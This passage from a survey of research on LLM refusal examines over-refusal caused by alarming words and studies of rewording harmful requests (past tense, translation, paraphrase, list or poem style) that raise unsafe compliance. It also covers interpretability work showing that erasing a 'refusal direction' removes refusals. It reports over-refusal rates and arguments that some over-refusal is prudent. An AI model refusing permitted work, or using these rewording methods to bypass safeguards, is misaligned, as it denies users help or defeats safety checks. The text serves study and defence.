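Here ℓ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on harmful requests. As with the temperature rule, the first sum falls whether the model relies on the word "fake" or "video". Correcting the mistake requires harmless requests about videos in the second sum, but a general collection of instructions may contain very few requests that resemble the harmful ones.

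To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained, the trigger. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept every object and action but changed the wording, level 2 could drop one element, and level 3 could drop several. At level 3, the filing-cabinet request became one about obtaining documents safely from an office.

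They fine-tuned two models on the original harmful requests, with *α* at 0.2. The models were Llama 2 and a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. The table shows the percentage of the harmless requests that each model refused.

| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
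| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals fall as the requests move away from the training data, as the hypothesis predicts, though Llama 2's rate already fell from 22% to 3% before training. Changing the wording while keeping the content lowered refusals by less than one percentage point in both models. Most of the drop came when objects and actions disappeared from the requests. The models seem to have learned to refuse a kind of situation, such as someone taking documents from an office, more than a particular phrasing. However, Level 1 rewrites can keep the main nouns, so a rule about nouns could produce much the same result.

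This is a failure to track the task, because opening a cabinet legally and breaking into it are different tasks. It differs from lexical overfitting because the triggers contain no openly harmful words.

The remedy is to add the triggers to the training data as harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set. With the triggers, Llama 3 refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard subset instead of nearly 100%, and 21% of the ordinary requests in Koala instead of 57%. But its compliance with harmful SORRY-Bench requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When they used level 3 rewrites as the harmless examples, Koala refusals rose to 60%. Harmless examples therefore seem to work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones.

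The size of the improvement is less certain. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but in their own figures this model refused more often afterward than before training, when it refused only 5% of Koala and 17% of the OR-Bench subset. The Alpaca model is also a strange comparison, and probably makes the method look better than it is. It refused 96% of grade-school arithmetic problems after training on thousands of ordinary requests, while a similar model that Kim and Kim fine-tuned on only 1,024 ordinary examples still solved 57% of problems from the same benchmark, though with worked examples in the prompt.

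### Stock phrases and reasons

The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. Kim and Kim's further experiments help explain why leaving out the stock refusal sentence reduced over-refusal so much.

| Form of the training refusals | Compliance with XSTest's safe requests |
| --- | --- |
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
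| One of 15 varied refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with only 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests in every case. Even the polite opening, which contains no refusal, lowered compliance sharply. A likely explanation is that a fixed opening suits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it from any cue those requests share. To predict an explanation that names counterfeiting, however, the model has to register that the request is about counterfeiting.

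Kim and Kim also examined which words in 79 of XSTest's safe requests most affected the model's output. After training with the stock sentence, the most influential words were risky ones in 61% of cases and words of little relevance in another 30%. After training on reasons alone, they were words central to the request's meaning in 99% of cases.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. They ran a version for each of five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and the 256 harmful training requests included about 51 for each word. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests per word. When "shoot" was the chosen word, compliance on harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%, while in the other four versions it was 88% or 90%. The result for "money" is much weaker, because compliance fell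 from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% in every other version. Only six points of that drop, or three requests out of 50, are specific to the word.

The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put a few sample refusals in an untuned Llama's prompt, the model complied with 52% of XSTest's safe requests if the samples included the stock sentence and 81% if they gave only reasons. It complied with 4% and 6% of AdvBench's harmful requests, respectively. The model evidently already had much of the ability to tell safe requests from harmful ones, and the stock sentence made it use less of that ability.

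### Harmless sums in harmful stories

In XSTest the alarming word usually has an innocent meaning. In arithmetic problems, by contrast, the story can describe real wrongdoing while the task is only a calculation. In one problem from ToxicGSM, Rachel steals $200, spends a quarter of it on lunch and half on drugs, and the task is to work out how much she has left ($50). For the rule against reversing words, a similar request would be "Ann reverses four words and then six more. How many is that?" A model can answer "ten" without reversing any words.

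In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built the 1,900 problems in ToxicGSM from an ordinary set of school math problems. A model with few restrictions rewrote each story to include harmful or sensitive content while keeping the calculation the same. A second model solved the rewritten problems, and human reviewers checked them. The new problems share nearly all their mathematical terms with the originals but only about half their other vocabulary.

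Basu and colleagues measured correct answers and harmful wording, but not refusals. Since a refusal can't count as a correct answer, the accuracy figures still give an upper limit on refusals. LlamaMath, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 85% of the problems, so it refused at most 15%. This is weak evidence about refusal training, because LlamaMath's developers started from a base model and trained it on mathematics. Qwen3-4B, a general assistant, is a better test. It solved 78%, but only 49% when also instructed to avoid harmful content and answer unsafe requests with a safe alternative. Some of that drop may have come from refusals or altered problems, but Basu and colleagues don't report how much.

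Whether a refusal here would be a mistake depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. If the rule concerns the task, refusing is clearly a mistake, because the answer would be the same if Rachel had earned the money and spent it on books, and anyone could work it out on a calculator. Basu and colleagues worry instead that a tutoring system might repeat violent or degrading stories to children who copy problems from a worksheet. Their solution is to adjust the model's activations so that it answers the sum without the harmful framing. In one example, the adjusted model solved Rachel's problem and changed "drugs" to "medicines". LlamaMath's accuracy rose to between 88% and 90%, depending on the adjustment.

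Answering seems better than refusing, since the child has already read the story and a refusal would leave them without help. But if a story sounded like a child's account of something that had really happened, a good tutor would respond to that as well as solving the sum.

### Words as evidence

Over-refusal shows that words influence refusal, but not that the task has no influence. Suppose a model refuses when

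*aH* + *bW* + noise > *c*,

where *H* is 1 if the task is harmful and 0 if not, *W* is 1 if the wording is alarming and 0 if not, and *c* is a threshold. Refusing harmless requests more often when their wording is alarming shows that *b* is above zero. It reveals nothing about *a*, which could be much larger. Estimating *a* takes a test of sensitivity.

XSTest's contrasts come close to changing the task while keeping the words the same. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe requests and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 6.4% and 97.5%. So the change of task strongly affected even Llama 2, the model that best illustrates lexical overfitting. But the edits do change a few words, so a rule about pairs of words, such as "kill" with "person", could explain part of the gap. High refusal rates on the standard harmful test sets don't show whether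 models track the task or the words either, because *Intent Laundering* finds that those sets rely heavily on overt cue words.

Giving words some weight can be reasonable. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a certain phrase is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, a request containing the phrase has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If helping with a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is the better policy whenever that chance exceeds about 1%. A model following this policy would refuse every request containing the phrase, even though about 98% of those requests would be harmless.

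Röttger and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model much safer, and suggest refusing violent requests set in fiction might be justified. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. It says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution", because the model is now more capable in that field. The refusals of ordinary biology questions may come from a similar choice.

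The argument works only when the rest of the request leaves real doubt about the task. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the last two words remove that doubt, so "kill" provides no further evidence. A cautious model should answer that question but might still refuse one about taking prohibited items into a secure area. The August 2026 figures look more like this kind of caution than a fixed reaction to words, since all six models refused under 3% of XSTest's safe requests but up to 45% of FalseReject. But XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar requests. Testing the models on new requests that are just as clearly harmless, but use alarming words not found in XSTest, would help show whether they have learned to disregard such words in general or only familiar ones.

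## The same request in different sentences

The example of the car's reverse gear puts an alarming word in a harmless request. The opposite test keeps a harmful task and changes only the wording of the request. Ordinary rephrasing is the mildest version, because any capable model can understand the new wording as easily as the old. If a model refuses one wording but not the other, poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

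### Questions and instructions

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that sentence type matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The harmful requests were originally questions, such as how to break into a house. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each question as an instruction, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. They trained one version of the model on the questions, another on the instructions and a third on an equal mix of the two.

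A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. Training on questions gave low scores, but not as low as the other two kinds of training. The question-trained model also complied with harmful instructions more often, so refusal carried over only partly from questions to instructions.

Some of this gap may exist because the conversion sometimes changed the task. One of the examples that guided GPT-3.5 Turbo turned "Is drinking cool?" into "List reasons why drinking is cool", which asks for one side of an argument instead of a judgment. Even a faithful conversion can change what counts as a good answer. "How do I reverse a word?" calls for a method, while "Reverse the word 'lamp'" calls for "pmal". Bianchi and colleagues also warn that their test requests vary little in phrasing.

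Bianchi and colleagues report a second contrast that looks similar but is weaker evidence. Even without safety training, the model disagreed with hateful claims when asked for its opinion, then argued for the same claims when instructed to. They call this inconsistent, but giving an opinion and writing an argument are different tasks, so a model that treats them differently hasn't failed a test of invariance.

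### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a much larger gap in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past. Under the word-reversal rule, "Reverse the word 'boy'" might become "What did people get when they reversed 'boy'?" GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the rewritten ones.

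The 88% figure is the share of requests that drew at least one unsafe answer in 20 attempts, each with a new rewrite and a new answer. With one attempt, the figure was 57%. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because an average failure rate of 1% per attempt can grow to at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, over 20 attempts. In practice it grows less. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, sent GPT-4o each JailbreakBench request 100 times in its original wording, and only 3% of the requests ever drew an unsafe answer.

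Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4, with 20 attempts for each rewritten request.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
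| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

The future-tense version also turns the request into a question and allows 20 attempts, so it helps separate the effect of the past tense from the effect of rewriting in general. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the effect depends on the past tense, while for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, most of it appears with either tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the tenses differ because refusal data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models may treat questions about history as more innocent. That treatment would often be reasonable, since people do ask about past crimes to understand them.

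The rewritten request may no longer be the same task. The judges partly addressed this by checking each answer against the original request, since an answer that does what the original asked is unsafe whatever the tense of the question. But their counts of such answers differed. Llama 3 70B, which was instructed to require specific details, put GPT-4o's figure at 65% instead of 88%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also note that many of the o1 models' "unsafe" answers were generic, such as describing how one might write an article without writing it.

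The rewrites worked less well for very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. Here the rewriting probably changed the task, because a question about the past isn't a request for a poem. The rewrites also worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is because such requests contain more conspicuous words. If so, the remaining refusals depended partly on vocabulary.

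They then tried to fix this in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a stock refusal. They tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, unsafe compliance fell from 74% to 24%, and the share of 100 harmless but borderline requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, unsafe compliance fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

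The repair also worked on harmful tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model hadn't just memorised the 50 requests. It may still have learned a rule about form, such as refusing questions about how people used to do things. The borderline requests can't rule this out, because they match the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. Harmless history questions would have tested this directly.

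Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify the failure as mismatched generalization, because past-tense requests probably weren't in the refusal training data. They also conjecture that refusal generalizes better across languages than across tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but must represent tenses differently. They didn't test this by examining a model's internal representations.

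Later models still had this weakness. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) reported results for 60 prohibited questions, each asked in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but their most common failures were on requests put in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense requests better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. These findings are qualitative, and OpenAI found that the automatic grader made many errors.

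Two of OpenAI's examples show that the same rewriting can produce very different tasks. When asked about effective tactics for promoting racism in the past, Opus 4 listed segregation laws, apartheid and propaganda, as a history textbook might. When asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, o4-mini described their methods in detail. OpenAI presents both as failures, but only the second clearly gives the help the original request was for.

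More recently, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested the effect of vocabulary by replacing words strongly associated with refusal in harmful requests to five Qwen3.5 models. Among requests that the models had originally refused, this lowered refusal by 20 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 8 points in the 27-billion one. On XSTest's unsafe contrasts, however, refusal fell more in the larger model, by 24 points compared with 18 in the smaller one. Yet on the first set of requests, the share of answers that a judge model considered harmful rose by less than 3 points in every model. The models may have answered cautiously, or the new words may have made some requests milder.

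### Five versions of every request

A study of one kind of rewording can't show whether wording matters in general or the researchers have found an unusual weak spot. Zhou and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of several kinds in August 2026. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, and tested each in five forms:

- the standard English wording
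- a paraphrase, produced by machine-translating the request out of English and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

Zhou and colleagues prepared every version in advance, so all five models received the same text. Some earlier studies had the model under test translate the requests, so their results mix its skill at translation with its tendency to refuse. Preparing the versions with another chatbot can also distort the test, because that chatbot may refuse to rewrite the most harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided this by using translation software, which doesn't refuse, and used a language model only for the indirect questions.

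The five models gave 9,250 answers with the randomness setting at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer refused and whether it gave useful harmful help. Anthropic made none of the five models, so the judge was not grading models from its own developer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with a human annotator on unsafe compliance was 0.92 for answers to English requests, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed ones. GPT-4o, as a second judge, gave the same verdict on 95% of 250 answers. Their agreement on the chance-corrected scale was only 0.67, because most answers were safe and two judges would often agree by chance.

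Averaged over the models, unsafe compliance ranged from 8% to 13% depending on the form, and no form had the highest rate for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four reformulations with the standard wording on each model, for 20 comparisons in total. After correction for the number of tests, six differences were statistically significant. Five were decreases in unsafe compliance, and the sixth was an increase for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

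These comparisons could easily miss moderate effects, because only requests whose outcome changes provide information. A typical comparison had 26 such requests, and the test would reliably detect an effect only if nearly four in five of them changed in the same direction.

Unsafe compliance can fall without refusals rising. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received requests in Chinese, its unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, but its refusals also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. At least a third of its Chinese answers therefore neither refused nor gave useful harmful help. Some may have been vague, and the 256-token limit may have cut off others before the harmful part, a possibility Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-V3's results on indirect questions are easier to interpret because its refusals rose from 77% to 86% as its unsafe compliance fell from 19% to 7%.

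### Stable averages, unstable decisions

The results change when the forms are considered together. The first three numeric columns below show the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The last shows the percentage of XSTest's 250 safe requests that the model answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Safe requests newly refused |
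| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18 |

Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of harmful requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in some other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more unsafe answers to the standard wording than to any other single form, yet testing only that wording missed nearly half of the requests that could produce an unsafe answer. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard wording, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't switch from a safe answer to an unsafe one on any of the 370 requests, so chance doesn't explain the result for those two models.

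Averages can hide these changes because movements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that rewording *N* requests makes *b* of them unsafe and *c* of them safe. Then

change in the average = (*b* − *c*)/*N*,

share of decisions that change = (*b* + *c*)/*N*.

For GPT-4o mini in Chinese, *b* was 24 and *c* was 2, so 7% of the outcomes changed and the average rose by 5.9 percentage points. If 13 outcomes had changed in each direction, 7% would still have changed, but the average would have stayed the same.

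The threshold model used earlier for alarming words may explain this. Rewording may raise the evidence of harm for some requests and lower it for others. Requests far above the threshold are refused in any wording, while those near it may be refused in one wording and answered in another. Failures should then be concentrated in certain requests, and they were. If each form had failed on an unrelated set of requests, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed in at least one form, depending on the model tested. The actual range was 12% to 28%. The threshold model also predicts that rewording will cause some harmless requests to be refused, and the last column shows that this happened.

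Models that judge safety can have the same problem. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how Llama Guard 3, a guard model, scored several phrasings of a refusal. Every phrasing averaged close to 1, the safe end of the scale. But for each alternative phrasing, the score on at least one prompt differed by more than 0.9 from the score for the original refusal. A judge that agrees well with human judges on average can therefore still be wrong about a particular pair of answers.

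The results for harmless requests are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues point out that XSTest covers different topics from the harmful set, so the two rates of change aren't directly comparable. They also measured the effect of chance only on harmful requests. Many XSTest requests depend on English words with two senses, and if translation software turned a can of coke into a can of cocaine, a refusal would be correct.

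A larger study of harmless rewording also has problems. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 requests. They compared every request a model refused with similar ones it had answered. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of requests. By the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its other decisions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

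The models differ widely on this measure despite having the same refusal rate, but the measure is hard to interpret. It rises when the words of the refused request, and the model's predictions as it reads them, differ more from those of the answered requests, so a high value could also mean that the requests weren't close paraphrases. Anonto and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a different set of tests, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% using judge models, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

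Zhou and colleagues list further limits of their study. Three of their four reformulations used the same translation software, so they are less varied than they look. The fourth, indirect questions, didn't use it and exposed new failures on between 1% and 5% of requests in the three models for which they give figures. The check for chance covered only two models and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

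All five models are also older than the current generation. The models tested in August 2026 refuse almost none of XSTest's safe requests in their standard wording, but this doesn't show that they would answer the same requests in other wordings.

The results also depend on which forms were tested, and the past tense wasn't among them. GPT-4o failed on 12% of requests in any of the five forms, but on 57% after a single past-tense rewrite. The two studies used different requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the past tense was an unusually weak spot, and that a uniformly dangerous form may exist even though none of the four tested was one.

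### Requests for a list or a poem

Many requests specify a style as well as a subject. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the subject alone. The increase was largest in the Mistral family and smallest, sometimes negative, in Gemma and Llama. It did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

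However, removing the style phrase can also remove the task. Shortening "Make a list of five words spelled backwards" to "Words spelled backwards" removes the instruction to make a list, so a definition would be a reasonable reply. Some models may have complied less often with the bare phrases simply because the task was unclear.

Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments avoid much of this problem. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, which asked for a list when training some copies and a poem when training others. They then tested each copy with harmful requests on the same subjects in several styles. Unsafe compliance rose most when the request's style matched the training data. Moving the style phrase from the beginning to the end made little difference, so the model hadn't just learned to comply with a particular opening. Adding instructions without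 a style phrase reduced the effect.

A harmless style that appears mostly in answered requests comes to predict compliance, the reverse of a refusal trigger. Xiao and colleagues also found that style phrases linked to greater compliance were more common in the instruction data of the public OLMo models.

Their remedy was to add 50 harmful requests with safe answers to 10,000 harmless ones, all in the same style. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on poems alone raised its unsafe compliance on poem requests by 39 percentage points. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the rise to 17 points, and adding poem-style ones eliminated it. For lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as list-style ones. Refusal therefore sometimes carries over to a new style without safety examples in that style.

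### Related requests and equivalent ones

Addepalli and colleagues tested far more wordings than the other studies. They generated about 1,000 paraphrases and 1,000 related questions for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers when given each request once in its original wording. But at least one paraphrase drew an unsafe answer for 67% of the requests, and at least one related question did for 89%.

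These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The table gives the average percentage of individual wordings that got an unsafe answer, calculated from the mean number of failures per request.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Related questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 26 | 12 |
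| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 36 | 10 |

GPT-4o gave safe answers to about 98% of the paraphrases, and its failures were concentrated in certain requests. A third of the requests never got an unsafe answer across 1,000 paraphrases, while 6% got one on at least 100. If every paraphrase had carried the same independent 2.2% risk, almost every request would have failed at least once.

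The related questions are a weaker test of invariance. Addepalli and colleagues derived them from possible harmful answers to the original request, so a question might ask about only one detail of an answer. For example, the answer "pmal" could lead to the question "Is 'pmal' a word in any language?", which is related to reversing "lamp" but doesn't require it. They used numerical representations of meaning to measure how close two requests were, and they acknowledge that requests can be close on this measure but differ in meaning. The judge also assessed each answer against the new question, whereas the judges in the tense study used the original request.

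The bottom half of the table suggests that many of the related questions were different tasks. The three models there gave unsafe answers to related questions less than half as often as to paraphrases, most likely because many of the related questions asked for something milder. The 89% therefore shows that GPT-4o could be led to give unsafe answers on nearly all of these subjects, but only the paraphrase results come close to showing that it responds differently to the same task when the wording changes.

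In her talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) concluded that safety training "does generalize partly, but not completely". The paraphrase results support both parts of this conclusion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, paraphrasing hardly changed the average, and Zhou and colleagues found much the same with their reformulations. The models in the top half of the table rarely failed on the original wording, even over 100 attempts per request, but did fail on some paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these models had trained on the benchmark's requests. If so, their near-perfect scores on the original wording partly reflect familiarity with it, and the 2% failure rate on paraphrases is a better estimate of how they would treat the same tasks in a user's own words.

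## What refusal looks like inside the model

When a model refuses a harmful request in one wording but answers it in another, it may have failed to detect the harm in the second wording, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a request.

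### A direction from two averages

The usual method compares averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through a chat model. Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. When the model processes these tokens, it has already read the whole request and is about to reply. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations at each marker token in every layer. At one layer and one token, let **x**(*q*) be the list of numbers for request *q*. For harmful instructions *h*₁ to *h*ₙ and harmless ones *b*₁ to *b*ₙ,

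**μ** = (1/*n*) Σ **x**(*h*ᵢ),

**ν** = (1/*n*) Σ **x**(*b*ᵢ),

**r** = **μ** − **ν**.

The vector **r** points from the average activations for harmless instructions to the average for harmful ones. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (1, 1) for harmless instructions and (3, 1) for harmful ones, **r** would be (2, 0), and only the first number would matter. For a new request, researchers measure how far its activations extend along **r**, called its projection. A request at (2.5, 4) would have a projection of 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1.

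Each combination of layer and marker token gives a candidate for **r**. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on 64 further instructions while changing the model's other behavior least.

A direction could separate the two sets of instructions without causing refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested its effect by changing the activations. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when they could no longer represent the direction, and refused harmless requests when it was added. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

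In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in twelve one-billion-parameter models. Erasing a model's own refusal direction made it answer 2.8 to 4.3 times as many plain harmful requests. In the three models where they erased a random direction instead, the share of these requests they answered changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. But for five of the twelve models, no candidate direction met all the selection criteria that Arditi and colleagues had used, so a model doesn't always have one clean refusal direction.

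Chang and colleagues also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.95 between models built on the same pretraining run, and about zero between models from separate runs on the same data. A refusal direction's numbers are therefore specific to one pretraining run, even though the direction has a similar effect in every model.

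The "refusal direction" is named for what it does when researchers add or erase it, which leaves open what it represents. It is a difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions, so it combines every feature that separates the two sets. Those features include harmfulness, the models' refusals, and probably the openly alarming words in most of the harmful instructions. In the yoga answer, Gemma may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then produced the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal.

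### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harm from refusal. They had noticed that refusal can depend on the marker tokens after the request, which suggested that the model decides whether to refuse at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker token before the answer.

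Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so researchers can't tell from most requests whether a model's activations reflect harm or refusal. Mistakes, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, separate the two. Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

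| Misjudged request | At the last token of the request | At the last marker token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, but the model answered | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | closer to answered harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

The model's activations at the last word of a request grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those a few tokens later grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. If a model wrongly refused to explain how to kill a Python process, for example, its activations would resemble those for harmless requests at the word "process" and those for refused requests a few tokens later.

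The difference between the two clusters at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so this test alone can't show that the two play different roles.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm recognition from refusal with a "reply inversion" task. After a request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" normally begins a helpful answer and "No" a refusal, but here "Certainly" marks a request as harmful. Pushing the model toward classifying the request as harmful should therefore have the opposite effect on its answer from pushing it toward refusing. The table shows the typical results they reported.

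| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to make a cake | none | No |
| How to make a cake | toward harmfulness | Certainly |
| How to make a cake | toward refusal | No |
| A harmful request | none | Certainly |
| A harmful request | away from harmfulness | No |
| A harmful request | toward refusal | No |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the model answered "No", which in this task means the request is harmless. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, the model should have kept answering "Certainly". The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction changed the first word of its answer.

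The experiment provides less evidence about refusal as a decision, because "No" answers the question, whereas a model that refused would decline to answer it. The refusal direction may therefore represent a tendency to open with a negative more than a decision to withhold help. It would still differ from a judgment of harm.

Two other results suggest that the judgment of harm is more stable than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness readings hardly changed. They also built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the activations it produces look harmful. On one set of harmful requests that used persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly using Qwen2's activations, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

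These findings suggest that the model represents whether a request is harmful, and that refusal is a separate step that normally follows. If so, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it, which may explain some of the failures on past-tense and paraphrased requests. Training would then need to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal, and teaching the model more about harm would do little. Later work has tested both premises.

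### Does the harmfulness reading follow the words?

The first premise requires the harmfulness direction to represent harm rather than a feature of wording that usually accompanies it. Chang and colleagues tested this on 75 base models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets, after giving them all the same safety training. They computed each model's harmfulness direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had. They then measured about 3,200 other harmful prompts along this direction.

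For 21 of the 25 datasets, models from separate pretraining runs agreed almost perfectly on which prompts had the highest readings, with a correlation of 0.99. Such close agreement is suspicious, because the same kind of pair agreed much less about which prompts to refuse, with an average correlation of 0.81. The cause turned out to be the last token of each prompt. Let *p*ᵢ be the reading for prompt *i*, *p̄* the average of all the readings, and *m*ᵢ the average for prompts that end in the same token as prompt *i*. The share of the variation that the last token explains is

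*η*² = Σ (*m*ᵢ − *p̄*)² / Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

This share was between 97% and 99% in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs. In the other four it was between 3% and 5%, and Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction represents there.

The instructions used to compute the direction offer an explanation. Of the harmful ones, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The rest presumably ended mostly in punctuation. To see how this could affect the direction, suppose the activations for a request are roughly

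**x** = *H***u** + *W***v** + *E***e** + everything else,

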